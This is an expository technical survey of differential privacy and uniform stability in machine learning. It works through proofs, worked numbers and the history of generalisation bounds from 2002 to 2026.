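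Group privacy also links the two definitions of neighbouring datasets. Dwork and colleagues used the replace-one convention in 2006 and moved to the add-or-remove convention in the journal version. By the group formula with k = 2, an (ε, δ) guarantee under add-or-remove becomes (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) under replace-one. The converse fails in general because, as *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (2025) explains, no chain of replacements connects datasets of different sizes. For example, an algorithm that publishes the exact number of records is perfectly private under replace-one but not private at all under add-or-remove. But if the algorithm accepts a blank record, replacing an example with a blank amounts to removing it, and Steinke notes that the guarantee carries over with the same parameters. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) describes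 a third convention based on this idea, which compares an example only with a blank and so keeps the dataset size fixed during training.

An ε is hard to interpret unless we know whether it uses the add-or-remove or replace-one convention. Most software for private machine learning reports ε under add-or-remove, which limits how well an observer can tell whether someone's record was in the data. But sometimes the observer already knows the record was included and wants to learn its contents, such as the label. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by swapping one training record for a specially constructed one, training repeatedly, and trying to tell which of the two records each run had used. The models leaked more than the add-or-remove bound allows, but no more than the replace-one bound.

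### Max-KL stability

The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, equals the average privacy loss over outputs on S. Pure differential privacy bounds the maximum loss instead, so it is also called max-KL stability. A name without "privacy" in it also suits the purpose of Bassily and colleagues, who note that stable algorithms are desirable even when the data do not concern people. For example, overfitting a catalogue of stars produces a bad model even though it violates nobody's privacy.

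Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, argues that an analyst who chooses each step after seeing earlier results becomes part of the algorithm. Under the older kinds of stability, each step can be stable while the whole process is not, because the analyst may react sharply to a small change in a result. We can't restrict how analysts think, so we need a measure of change that no further processing can increase. The distance between output distributions in differential privacy has this property.

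Other measures have it too, so this alone does not single out differential privacy. Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025), in *Differential privacy from axioms*, give a stronger reason. They consider any measure of privacy that meets four requirements:

- reordering the dataset or relabelling the possible examples does not make an algorithm less private;
- a private algorithm does not allow anyone to reconstruct nearly the whole dataset;
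- the total privacy cost of several algorithms grows more slowly than their number;
- using k times as much data can reduce the privacy cost by a factor of about k.

They prove that, for any algorithm that is private under such a measure, there is a differentially private algorithm that solves the same statistical problems with polynomially more data. With the best known composition rate, n examples become roughly n², so 1,000 would become about a million. The theorem also supplies a new algorithm instead of showing that the original one was differentially private. Still, it means that a weaker definition can't make a fundamentally wider range of problems solvable unless it gives up one of the four requirements.

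## Why differential privacy is the stricter condition

Steinke and Zakynthinou call differential privacy "qualitatively a stricter requirement" than uniform stability. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, every differentially private algorithm is uniformly stable, with a γ that we can calculate from ε and δ. But a uniformly stable algorithm may have no privacy at all, even if γ = 0.

### From private outputs to stable losses

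Let A be an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm and ℓ a loss with values between 0 and 1. For two neighbouring datasets S and S′ and a test point z, let a and b be the expected losses at z of A(S) and A(S′).

1. The expected value of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the integral of the probability that it exceeds t, so a = ∫₀¹ Pr[ℓ(A(S), z) > t] dt, and likewise for b.

2. For each t, the models whose loss at z exceeds t form a set of outputs. Differential privacy applies to this set, so Pr[ℓ(A(S), z) > t] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ℓ(A(S′), z) > t] + δ.

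3. Integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives a ≤ e^ε b + δ.

4. Subtracting b gives a − b ≤ (e^ε − 1)b + δ, which is at most e^ε − 1 + δ because b ≤ 1. The same argument with S and S′ exchanged bounds b − a.

So A has uniform stability γ = e^ε − 1 + δ. This is the averaged version of uniform stability, because a and b are averages over the algorithm's random choices. If we fix the seed, a private algorithm such as randomised response can still have γ = 1.

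Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *Learning with Differential Privacy*, prove the bound for δ = 0 and simplify it to 2ε for ε ≤ 1. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, prove the version with δ. They expect this bound to be loose because it must hold for every private algorithm.

Step 3 gives a tighter bound than the final one when the loss is small. If the expected loss on S′ is 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the expected loss on S is at most 0.0111 plus δ. Without an upper limit on the loss, an output with probability δ could change the expected loss by any amount.

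### The tight constant

Step 4 replaces b with 1, which is wasteful. If b is close to 1, a cannot be much larger than b, since a is also at most 1. We can use this by applying step 3 to 1 − ℓ, which also lies between 0 and 1, with the two datasets exchanged:

1 − b ≤ e^ε(1 − a) + δ.

Let d = a − b. Step 3 gives d ≤ (e^ε − 1)b + δ, and the new inequality gives d ≤ (e^ε − 1)(1 − a) + δ. Adding them, and noting that b + 1 − a = 1 − d, we get

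2d ≤ (e^ε − 1)(1 − d) + 2δ, and therefore d ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

No smaller constant works for every private algorithm. Consider an algorithm that looks only at the label of its first training example, which is 0 or 1. With probability δ it predicts that label for every x. Otherwise it uses randomised response, predicting that label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). Changing the first label changes the expected 0–1 loss by δ + (1 − δ)(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which equals the bound. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, obtain the same constant from a graph of the error rates an observer can achieve when trying to tell the two datasets apart.

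With δ = 10⁻⁶, which is too small to affect the digits shown, the two bounds on γ are:

| ε | e^ε − 1 + δ | (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1.718 | 0.462 |
| 8 | 2,980 | 0.9993 |

A loss between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1, so the simple bound is useless once ε exceeds about 0.69. The tight bound stays below 1 whenever δ < 1, but at ε = 8 it rules out almost nothing.

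Although differential privacy is the stricter condition, a private algorithm can have a larger γ than a non-private one. With λ = 0.1, L = 1 and n = 10,000, the regularised minimiser has γ ≤ 0.002 but is not differentially private. To guarantee the same bound on γ from privacy alone, we would need ε ≈ 0.004.

More privacy doesn't always bring more stability, either. Boudou and colleagues study a model that many participants train together, each adding noise to the updates they send to a central server. Some participants may send malicious updates, so the server combines the updates using a rule designed to resist them. When ε is large, adding noise interferes with this rule and makes training less stable. Once there is enough noise that the malicious participants can't tell whether a particular example is in the honest participants' data, further noise makes training more stable. This is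 consistent with the table, because the bound on γ is loose when ε is large, so γ can rise without exceeding it.

### One loss or every loss

Uniform stability is defined for one chosen loss, while the bounds above hold for every loss between 0 and 1. We can see how much of the difference between the two conditions this explains by requiring uniform stability γ for all such losses at once.

An algorithm has total variation stability τ if

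|Pr[A(S) ∈ W] − Pr[A(S′) ∈ W]| ≤ τ

for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set W of outputs. This is the definition of differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = τ. It is also exactly the same as uniform stability τ under every loss between 0 and 1:

- Suppose the algorithm has uniform stability τ under every such loss. For any set W, take the loss that equals 1 if the model is in W and 0 otherwise, whatever the test point. The expected loss is then Pr[A(S) ∈ W], so this probability changes by at most τ.
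- Suppose instead that the algorithm has total variation stability τ. For any loss and test point, the probability that the loss exceeds t changes by at most τ for each t. Integrating over t from 0 to 1, as in the first proof, shows that the expected loss changes by at most τ.

The value of γ can depend heavily on the loss. In the Laplace mechanism example, the algorithm adds noise of scale 0.01 to the mean of 1,000 values, which gives ε = 0.1. Suppose it then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Under the loss |w − z|, γ is at most 0.001, because swapping one value changes the published number by at most 0.001 when the noise is the same. But suppose the loss is 1 if the published number exceeds 0.5005 and 0 otherwise. If a swap raises the true mean from 0.500 to 0.501, the expected loss rises by 1 − e^(−0.05) ≈ 0.049, which is nearly the largest change that ε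 = 0.1 allows.

Requiring stability under every loss also makes randomness necessary. If a deterministic algorithm returns different models w and w′ on two neighbouring datasets, the loss that equals 1 for w and 0 for every other model changes by 1. So the regularised minimiser has γ ≤ 0.002 under its own loss, but its total variation stability is 1, the worst possible value.

A bound that covers every loss can be far too loose for the one we care about. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (2026) compares such a bound with a direct analysis of methods that average many models. Suppose each model trains on a random fraction p of the n training examples and makes predictions between 0 and 1. Deleting an example can change the distribution of subsets by p in total variation, however large n is, because each subset includes that example with probability p. The direct analysis bounds the mean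 squared change in the averaged prediction by p/(4(n − 1)(1 − p)). With p = 1/2 and n = 1,001, the root-mean-square change is at most 0.016, while the bound based on total variation is 0.5. Part of the improvement comes from averaging over which example we delete, since deleting the most influential one can have a much larger effect.

### Additive and multiplicative closeness

Stability under every loss still doesn't guarantee privacy. Suppose an algorithm picks one of its n training examples at random and publishes it. Replacing one example moves a probability of at most 1/n from the old example to the new one, so the algorithm has total variation stability 1/n. With n = 1,000, the replacement changes the expected value of any loss between 0 and 1 by at most 0.001. Steinke and Zakynthinou note that revealing a single data point doesn't harm generalisation.

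But every run publishes somebody's complete record. If S′ contains an example z′ not in S, the algorithm publishes z′ with probability 1/n on S′ and probability 0 on S. Since e^ε times 0 is still 0, differential privacy requires δ ≥ 1/n for every ε. As with the lottery that publishes each record with a small probability, the algorithm satisfies the definition only with a δ too large to protect anyone.

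A 0.002-differentially private algorithm also has total variation stability of at most 0.001, but none of its outputs is more than about 0.2% more likely on one dataset than on its neighbour, so no output is strong evidence about a single record. The algorithm that publishes an example has the same additive bound, but an observer who sees z′ knows for certain that it was in the data.

Total variation and differential privacy therefore place very different limits on tests of which dataset the algorithm used. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) states that total variation is at most η exactly when the false-positive and false-negative rates of every such test add up to at least 1 − η. Suppose a test has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If η = 0.05, the test may still detect the other dataset in up to 5.1% of the runs that use it. Pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1, which implies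 nearly the same η, limits detection to 0.11%.

Additive bounds also add up when we use the data repeatedly. If we make 500 random draws from the same 1,000 records and publish each one, the bounds sum to only 0.5, but we can expect to reveal about 394 different records.

### Stable algorithms that are not private

The deterministic regularised minimiser is the simplest example of an algorithm that is uniformly stable but not differentially private. Wang and colleagues note that a deterministic algorithm whose output depends on its data can be stable but can't be private.

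Adding a little noise solves this for the regularised minimiser, but Wu and colleagues use their example of a constant loss to show that no fixed amount of noise works for every stable algorithm. For any scale of noise, an algorithm with γ = 0 can return models on neighbouring datasets that are too far apart for the noise to hide the difference.

A realistic loss can also ignore part of the output, such as a copy of the training data stored in the model file. The whole output is then not differentially private, even if the predictor is, and adding more noise to the predictions would not help.

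An algorithm can also leak its training data through a parameter that looks ordinary, rather than a separate attachment. Steinke and Zakynthinou consider rules that output 1 for every number at or above a threshold and 0 below it. If there is a gap between the largest training example labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1, every threshold in the gap gives zero training error. An algorithm can choose one whose last binary digits encode the entire dataset, because the first few digits are enough to classify the training examples correctly.

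### Noise scaled to the movement of the parameters

Argument stability bounds the distance between the parameter vectors an algorithm learns from neighbouring datasets. If this distance is at most D, we can make the algorithm private by adding a random vector κ to the parameters before publishing them. We use D to choose the distribution of κ. This method is called output perturbation.

For pure differential privacy, Wu and colleagues draw κ with a density proportional to e^(−ε‖κ‖/D). If the parameters without noise are w on one dataset and w′ on the other, the ratio of the densities at an output t is

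e^(ε(‖t − w′‖ − ‖t − w‖)/D) ≤ e^(ε‖w − w′‖/D) ≤ e^ε.

This is the proof for the Laplace mechanism with distances between vectors in place of distances between numbers. In d dimensions, the average length of κ is dD/ε, so it grows in proportion to the number of parameters even if D stays the same.

Gaussian noise grows more slowly but requires δ > 0. Suppose we add independent normal noise to each parameter, with standard deviation

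σ = D√(2 ln(1/δ))/ε.

This is Boudou and colleagues' formula applied to a single release. For the regularised minimiser with D = 0.002, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, it gives σ ≈ 0.0105.

We can check directly that this σ is enough. The privacy loss, the logarithm of the density ratio, depends only on the noise in the direction from w to w′. If the parameters move by the full distance D, the privacy loss is normally distributed with mean D²/(2σ²) ≈ 0.018 and standard deviation D/σ ≈ 0.19. It exceeds ε = 1 only when it is more than five standard deviations above its mean, which happens with probability about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. This is below δ, so the output is (1, 10⁻⁶)-differentially private. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so the same σ works for 10 parameters and for 1,000.

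The length of the noise vector still grows with the dimension d, in proportion to √d. The table gives root-mean-square values for both kinds of noise. Its last column shows the effect on a linear prediction, which is the inner product of the parameters with a fixed description x of length 1.

| Noise | Parameters | Length of noise vector | Change in a linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure, ε = 1 | 10 | 0.021 | 0.0066 |
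| Pure, ε = 1 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.063 |
| Gaussian, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 0.033 | 0.0105 |
| Gaussian, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.0105 |

With L = 1, the expected loss at any test point changes by at most the length of the noise vector. In 10 dimensions this bound is small for either kind of noise. In 1,000 dimensions it is 0.33 for Gaussian noise, but for the noise used in pure differential privacy it exceeds 1 and is useless. The bound is too loose for linear models, because most of the noise is perpendicular to a given x and doesn't affect the prediction. Gaussian noise changes a linear model's prediction by about 0.01 in both 10 and 1,000 dimensions.

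Argument stability and noise are enough for privacy under any loss, but the resulting model may not be useful. Wu and colleagues point out that without the Lipschitz condition, a small change in the parameters could cause a large change in loss.

Their experiments suggest that the method can work well in practice. They trained linear models to predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin from medical and genetic data. Earlier work on the same data used the functional mechanism, which adds noise to the training objective, and found the accuracy unacceptable even at ε = 5. Output perturbation gave accurate models at ε = 0.3 when they tuned the settings privately on the data, and even at ε = 0.1 when they fixed the settings without looking at the data. Choosing λ by comparing results on the training data would break the privacy guarantee, since λ could then reveal something about the records.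 The more accurate models also made it easier to infer a patient's genetic markers from the dose and other background information.

In one dimension, *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) uses output perturbation to derive limits on the accuracy of stable estimators from limits for private ones. If a stable estimator were too accurate, adding Laplace noise to its output would give a private estimator more accurate than is possible. Conversely, taking a private estimator's expected output on each dataset gives a stable estimator. If the outputs lie between −r and r, this expectation changes by at most 2r(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) when we swap one example. But the expectation is deterministic, so publishing it is private only if it is the same for every dataset.

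### Why the loss can't set the noise level

We can't scale the noise to γ instead of D, because a small γ doesn't guarantee a small D. The Lipschitz condition gives γ ≤ LD, so a bound on movement gives a bound on the change in loss, but we would need the reverse. Suppose a model has two parameters and its loss depends only on the first. If a swap changes the first by 0.002 and the second by 1,000, γ can be as small as 0.002, but noise of that scale would do nothing to hide the change in the second parameter.

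There is an exception when the loss increases in every direction away from the minimum. Watson, Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2020), in *Stability Enhanced Privacy and Applications in Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, consider losses that are λ-strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as fast as the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². Suppose the algorithm returns the exact minimiser w of the average loss on S, and w′ on the neighbouring dataset. Strong convexity makes the average loss on S at least (λ/2)‖w − w′‖² higher at w′ than at w. Uniform stability limits the same difference to γ, because it limits the change at every example. Therefore

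‖w − w′‖ ≤ √(2γ/λ).

This bound lets us choose the noise from γ, but because of the square root, we may add much more noise than we need. With γ = 0.002 and λ = 0.1, the bound allows the parameters to move by up to 0.2. For the regularised minimiser with the same γ and λ, we could prove directly that they move by at most 0.002, so relying on γ alone would mean adding 100 times as much noise. Watson and colleagues' result is most useful when someone has already proved a bound on γ but nobody has analysed how far the parameters move.

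The argument also requires the algorithm to reach the minimum. If training stops within distance c of it on each dataset, the bound increases by 2c. The argument doesn't cover a neural network whose hidden units we can reorder without changing any prediction, since its loss is the same at parameter vectors that are far apart.

### From total variation stability to privacy

Output perturbation needs parameters that we can add noise to. Blanc and colleagues prove a conversion that also works for other kinds of output, but it needs more data and a stronger form of total variation stability. They compare two independent samples of size n from the same distribution, S and S′, rather than two neighbouring datasets, so the samples may have no examples in common. For every data distribution, the total variation distance between the distributions of A(S) and A(S′), averaged over both samples, must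 be at most a constant ρ* below 1.

The theorem covers statistical tasks, where the data are independent draws from an unknown distribution and the distribution alone determines which answers are correct. If A gives a wrong answer with probability at most β, then there is an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm that solves the same task with failure probability at most 5β. It uses

m = n · O(log(1/β) · (log(1/β) + log(1/δ))/ε)

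examples. For β = 0.01, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 1, the expression in brackets is about 85, so the new algorithm needs 85 times as much data, multiplied by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

The construction, which closely follows earlier work by Bun and colleagues, turns stability into a vote:

1. Rewrite A so that its output distribution on each dataset stays the same, but runs with the same random seed usually agree. For at least 90% of seeds, there is then a single output that the algorithm returns on at least 90% of samples.

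2. Draw several seeds. For each one, run the rewritten algorithm on many separate batches of n examples and count how often each output occurs.

3. For each seed, use a differentially private procedure to select the most common output, and keep it only if its count is still large after adding noise. Replacing one example affects only one batch, so it changes at most one vote.

4. Return one of the outputs that remain, chosen at random.

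Blanc and colleagues assume that the set of possible examples is finite, and the new algorithm may take far longer to run than the original.

The stronger stability condition is essential. If neighbouring datasets give output distributions within τ of each other, then any two datasets give distributions within nτ, because n replacements turn one dataset into the other. An algorithm therefore qualifies if τ ≤ ρ*/n. The proof works only if ρ* is tiny, around 10⁻¹⁵. Publishing one random training example has τ = 1/n, which is far above this limit, and it doesn't qualify. When the population is very diverse, two independent samples have hardly any examples in common, so the total variation distance between their output distributions is close to 1.

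No conversion could work for that algorithm in general. Suppose someone secretly chooses a billion whole numbers at random from 1 to 10¹⁸, and the task is to name one of them after seeing 1,000 random draws from the chosen set. Publishing one of the draws always succeeds. Apart from the additive δ, a private algorithm is hardly more likely to name any particular draw than if that draw had not been in its data. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, its chance of succeeding by naming one of the 1,000 draws is at most about 0.1%.

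## What uniform stability guarantees about unseen data

If a learning algorithm has uniform stability γ, its average generalisation gap is at most γ, and the proof takes only a few lines. Bounding the gap for a single given dataset is much harder, and researchers found the best possible rate for such a bound only in 2026. We assume throughout that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the n examples are drawn independently from P.

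### The average gap

The proof swaps a training example zᵢ with a fresh example z′ drawn from P. Let Sⁱ be the dataset S with z′ in place of zᵢ.

1. The expected training loss is the average over i of E ℓ(A(S), zᵢ).

2. Since zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from the same distribution, exchanging them changes no expected value. The exchange turns S into Sⁱ and zᵢ into z′, so E ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) = E ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z′).

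3. The expected population loss is E ℓ(A(S), z′), because A(S) was trained without z′.

4. Subtracting, the expected gap is the average over i of E[ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z′)].

5. S and Sⁱ are neighbouring datasets, so each difference lies between −γ and γ. The expected gap therefore does too.

For a randomised algorithm, the same steps work with the averaged version of uniform stability, and the expected gap is then also averaged over the algorithm's random choices.

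No smaller bound is possible in general. Suppose P is continuous and the learned model has loss 1/2 − γ on its training examples and 1/2 everywhere else. Swapping an example changes the loss at only two points, by γ at each, so the algorithm has uniform stability γ. Its gap is exactly γ on every dataset.

### Why a single dataset is harder

Large gaps of opposite sign can cancel in an average over datasets. Markov's inequality turns a small average into a small probability of large values, but only for quantities that are never negative. The gap can be negative, as Feldman and Vondrák (2018) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, so we can't conclude from the average bound that the gap is below γ/β with probability 1 − β.

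Bousquet and Elisseeff bounded the mean squared gap, in which positive and negative gaps can't cancel, by 1/(2n) + 6γ. With n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01, this allows a root-mean-square gap of up to 0.25, or 25 times γ. Feldman and Vondrák improved the bound to 16γ² + 2/n, which lowers that limit to 0.042. Their proof replaces each training example before measuring the loss on it, which changes the average training loss only slightly. They then show that the remaining dependence between the n terms is weak.

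By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap then exceeds 0.42 in at most 1% of samples, which may be good enough for one model. But suppose we train with 100 different settings and keep the model with the lowest training loss. We then need a bound that holds for all 100 models at once. To keep the total failure probability at 1%, we can let each bound fail with probability at most β = 0.0001. Chebyshev's bound grows with 1/√β, so it rises from 0.42 to 4.2, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. A bound that grows with log(1/β) would only double.

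### Stability error and sampling error

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen split the gap into two parts. Let f̄(z) be the loss at z averaged over all the datasets that the algorithm might have received. Then the loss of the model we have is

ℓ(A(S), z) = f̄(z) + [ℓ(A(S), z) − f̄(z)],

and the gap is the sum of the gaps of these two terms. The function f̄ doesn't depend on the sample, so its gap is ordinary sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality bounds it by √(ln(1/β)/(2n)), or 0.015 for n = 10,000 and β = 0.01. Even an algorithm that ignores its data has an error of this kind. The term in brackets gives the stability error, which comes from using the same examples to choose the model and to test it.

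Since 2002, the main progress has been in bounding the stability error. The last column of this table gives the value of each term for n = 10,000, γ = 0.01 and β = 0.01, using natural logarithms and omitting constant factors.

| Year | Stability term | Value without constants |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | γ√(n log(1/β)) | 2.15 |
| 2018 | √(γ log(1/β)) | 0.21 |
| 2019 | γ log n · log(n/β) | 1.27 |
| 2020 | γ log n · log(1/β) | 0.42 |
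| August 2026 | γ log(1/β) | 0.046 |

The 2019 term is larger than the 2018 term here, but it shrinks faster as n grows. If γ = 1/√n, the 2018 term falls like n^(−1/4) and the 2019 term like 1/√n, up to logarithms.

### 2002: the gap as a function of n examples

Bousquet and Elisseeff bounded how much swapping one training example can change the gap between population loss and training loss. The population loss changes by at most γ. The training loss changes by at most γ because the model changes, plus at most 1/n because one example in the average changes. The gap therefore changes by at most c = 2γ + 1/n.

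McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function of n independent examples that changes by at most c when one of them changes. Such a function exceeds its mean by more than c√(n ln(1/β)/2) with probability at most β. Since the mean gap is at most γ, with probability at least 1 − β the gap is at most

γ + (2γ + 1/n)√(n ln(1/β)/2).

If γ is of order 1/n, this is as good as the sampling error. But regularised methods for convex problems generally do best with γ of order 1/√n, and then γ√n doesn't shrink as n grows. McDiarmid's inequality allows for all n examples pushing the gap in the same direction by the full amount. It uses stability only to calculate c.

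### 2018: a selection rule from differential privacy

Feldman and Vondrák used stability a second time in the proof of concentration, where they adapted an argument that Bassily and colleagues had developed for differentially private algorithms.

1. Imagine drawing m independent datasets, with m about 1/β, and running the algorithm on each. If a single gap exceeded t with probability β, the largest of the m gaps would exceed t about 63% of the time. So it is enough to bound the expected value of the largest gap, counting negative gaps as 0.

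2. Pick one of the m datasets at random, with probability proportional to e^(ε·gap/(2c)), where c = 2γ + 1/n as before. This rule is the exponential mechanism, a standard tool for making private choices. The choice is ε-differentially private, and the expected gap of the chosen dataset is within (2c/ε) ln m of the largest.

3. Apply the exchange argument to the chosen dataset. Exchanging one of its examples changes the loss by at most γ, and changes the probability of choosing that dataset by a factor of at most e^ε. The expected gap of the chosen dataset is therefore at most γ + e^ε − 1.

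4. The expected largest gap is then at most γ + e^ε − 1 + (2c/ε) ln m. A small ε makes the choice more stable but less accurate. The best compromise has ε of order √(c ln m), which gives a bound of order √((γ + 1/n) log(1/β)).

Step 3 depends on the multiplicative form of differential privacy. The exchange takes place in a different dataset for each of the m possible choices. If we knew only that each probability changes by at most τ, the errors could add up to mτ. Differential privacy bounds the change by a factor of e^ε, so each error is at most e^ε − 1 times a probability. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the total error is at most e^ε − 1.

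The extra datasets and the private choice exist only in the proof. The learning algorithm runs once, as usual, and doesn't have to be private.

### 2019 and 2020: smaller ranges and smaller datasets

A year later, Feldman and Vondrák replaced this argument with two reductions that they apply alternately.

We can reduce the problem to a smaller dataset by dividing the n examples into blocks of size n′ and writing the gap as an average of the gaps over the blocks. With the examples outside a block held fixed, each block is a smaller version of the original problem. Ignoring logarithms, McDiarmid's inequality bounds the gap in a block by about γ√n′ + 1/√n′. This is smallest when n′ = 1/γ, or 100 examples per block for γ = 0.01. The bound is then about 2√γ, so this short argument recovers the 2018 rate.

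The other reduction shrinks the range of the loss. At any fixed test point z, swapping one training example changes ℓ(A(S), z) by at most γ, so by McDiarmid's inequality the loss is usually within about γ√n of its average f̄(z). Subtracting f̄ and cutting off rare outliers therefore reduces the range from 1 to order γ√n. With this smaller range, it is worth shrinking the dataset again, and then the range again. This takes about log n rounds, each adding an error of order γ log(n/β).

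The difficult part is cutting off the outliers, which can shift the function's average over P away from 0. Subtracting the new average can then double γ, and repeated doubling would multiply the bound by 2 to a power of order √(log n). Feldman and Vondrák instead let the cut-off points vary slightly with the dataset, which keeps both the average and γ unchanged.

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy found a shorter proof with a better result in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2019; published 2020). For each position i, they replace zᵢ with a fresh example, train on the new dataset, and take the model's population loss minus its loss on the old zᵢ. Averaging this difference over the fresh example gives gᵢ. The gap differs from the average of the gᵢ by at most 2γ. Each gᵢ has mean 0 over zᵢ whatever the other examples are, and swapping any other example changes it by at most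 2γ. Bounding the gap therefore reduces to bounding a sum of weakly dependent terms.

They then bound the p-th moment of this sum, (E|X|^p)^(1/p). By Markov's inequality, a random variable exceeds e times its p-th moment with probability at most e^(−p). With p = ln(1/β), a moment bound proportional to p becomes a bound on the gap proportional to log(1/β). To control the dependence between the terms, they divide the dataset into blocks, the blocks into smaller blocks, and so on. Each of the about log₂ n levels (14 for n = 10,000) contributes an error of the same order, which produces the remaining factor of log n.

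### August 2026: counting fixed points

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed that factor by treating all the examples at once.

1. Subtract from each gᵢ its average given zᵢ alone. These averages are independent of each other and contribute only sampling error. The remainder hᵢ has mean 0 when we average over zᵢ with the other examples fixed, and also when we average over the others with zᵢ fixed.

2. Draw a second dataset, and flip a coin at each position to decide which of the two examples to use. Once both datasets are fixed, only the n coin flips are random. Apart from a correction that they bound separately, each hᵢ becomes a random sign εᵢ, either −1 or +1, times a function of the other signs.

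3. Let F be the sum of these terms. If the expected value of e^(t|F|) is at most a constant for some t of order 1/(nγ), then the p-th moment of F is at most of order pnγ. Dividing by n gives the desired pγ.

4. Elementary inequalities reduce this to showing that the expected value of the product (1 + ε₁a₁)(1 + ε₂a₂)…(1 + εₙaₙ) is at most a constant. Each aᵢ is a small function of the signs other than εᵢ and changes very little when any one of them flips.

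To bound the product, they interpret its expected value as a count. They draw a random number uᵢ between −1 and 1 for each position, then map each list of signs x to a new list whose i-th sign is +1 if uᵢ ≤ aᵢ(x) and −1 otherwise. A list x is a fixed point if the map leaves it unchanged, which happens with probability equal to the product of the factors (1 + xᵢaᵢ(x))/2. Summing these probabilities over all 2ⁿ lists gives the expected number of fixed points, which equals the expected product.

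If every aᵢ were 0, the map would send all lists to the same list, so it would have exactly one fixed point. Since the aᵢ are small and nearly constant, we should still expect about one. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen make this precise by counting pairs. They show that, given that x is a fixed point, the expected number of other fixed points is at most some K < 2. If N is the number of fixed points, then E[N(N − 1)] ≤ K·E[N]. Every whole number N satisfies N ≤ 1 + N(N − 1)/2, so E[N] ≤ 1 + (K/2)E[N], and hence E[N] ≤ 2/(2 − K), which doesn't depend on n.

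The final moment bound for the gap is 33pγ + √(2p/n). At n = 10,000, the 2020 moment inequality gives a coefficient of about 475 instead of 33.

In November 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen gave a different proof that also avoids the log n. It covers vectors such as gradients as well as losses, and its main sampling term depends on the variance of the loss on fresh data instead of the range of the loss. If a model's population loss is 0.01, this variance is at most 0.0099, compared with up to 0.25 for an arbitrary model, so the sampling error can be about five times smaller.

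### The bounds in numbers

Take n = 10,000, γ = 0.01 and β = 0.01 again, this time with the constants. The 2002 bound, in the form that Feldman and Vondrák quote, is

(4γ + 1/n)√(n ln(1/β)/2) + 2γ ≈ 6.1.

The version derived above for the replace-one convention gives 3.1. The August 2026 bound is

e[33γ ln(e²/β) + √((2/n) ln(e²/β))] ≈ 6.0,

of which 5.9 comes from the stability term. A loss between 0 and 1 can't have a gap above 1, so none of these bounds tells us anything at this sample size. Chebyshev's inequality with the 2018 bound on the mean squared gap does, because it gives 0.42.

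The improvement appears only with more data. In the next table, γ = 1/√n and β is still 0.01.

| n | γ | 2002, replace-one | August 2026 | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 3.06 | 6.02 | 0.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.042 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 3.04 | 0.060 | 0.0042 |

The 2002 bound stays at about 3 however large n is. The 2026 bound falls below 1 at about 363,000 examples. Chebyshev's bound is smaller than both in every row, and with γ = 1/√n it stays smaller than the 2026 bound until the failure probability β falls to about 10⁻⁵. With 100 million examples and β = 10⁻⁹, for example, the 2026 bound is 0.21 and Chebyshev's is 13.

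The large constants probably come from the proofs more than from the problem. Consider again the model whose loss is lower by γ on its own training examples, and suppose a fair coin flip decides its loss on each other point. With n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01, its gap exceeds about 0.02 in 1% of samples. So the true worst case lies between 0.02 and 0.42, and the theorems don't narrow that range.

### Rare features and the matching lower bound

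The August 2026 rate can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Liu and Lu took a first step towards showing this in 2020 by building a stable algorithm whose gap is at least γ/4 + 1/(32√n) with probability at least 3/64. Their result shows that the bound needs both the γ and 1/√n terms, but not that the stability term has to grow with log(1/β).

A natural attempt to prove that the gap can reach about γp fails because it requires the loss to change too much. Suppose each example carries a random sign, and let T be the sum of the signs in the training set. The learner lowers its loss by γT on positive examples and raises it by γT on negative ones. These changes cancel on fresh data, but they lower the average training loss by γT²/n. With probability roughly e^(−p), T is about √(np), so the gap is about γp. But the loss then has to move by γ√(np) at each point. With n = 10,000, γ = 0.01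 and p = 4, that is 2, twice the whole range of the loss. Limiting the change to the allowed range destroys the effect exactly where γp would exceed the sampling error.

Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, solved this by using exponentially many features, each assigning an independent random sign to every example. A feature's score is the sum of its signs over the training set. Any one feature has probability below e^(−n/32) of scoring n/4 or more, which requires at least 5/8 of its signs to be positive. But because there are so many features, the probability that at least one scores this high is about e^(−p/2).

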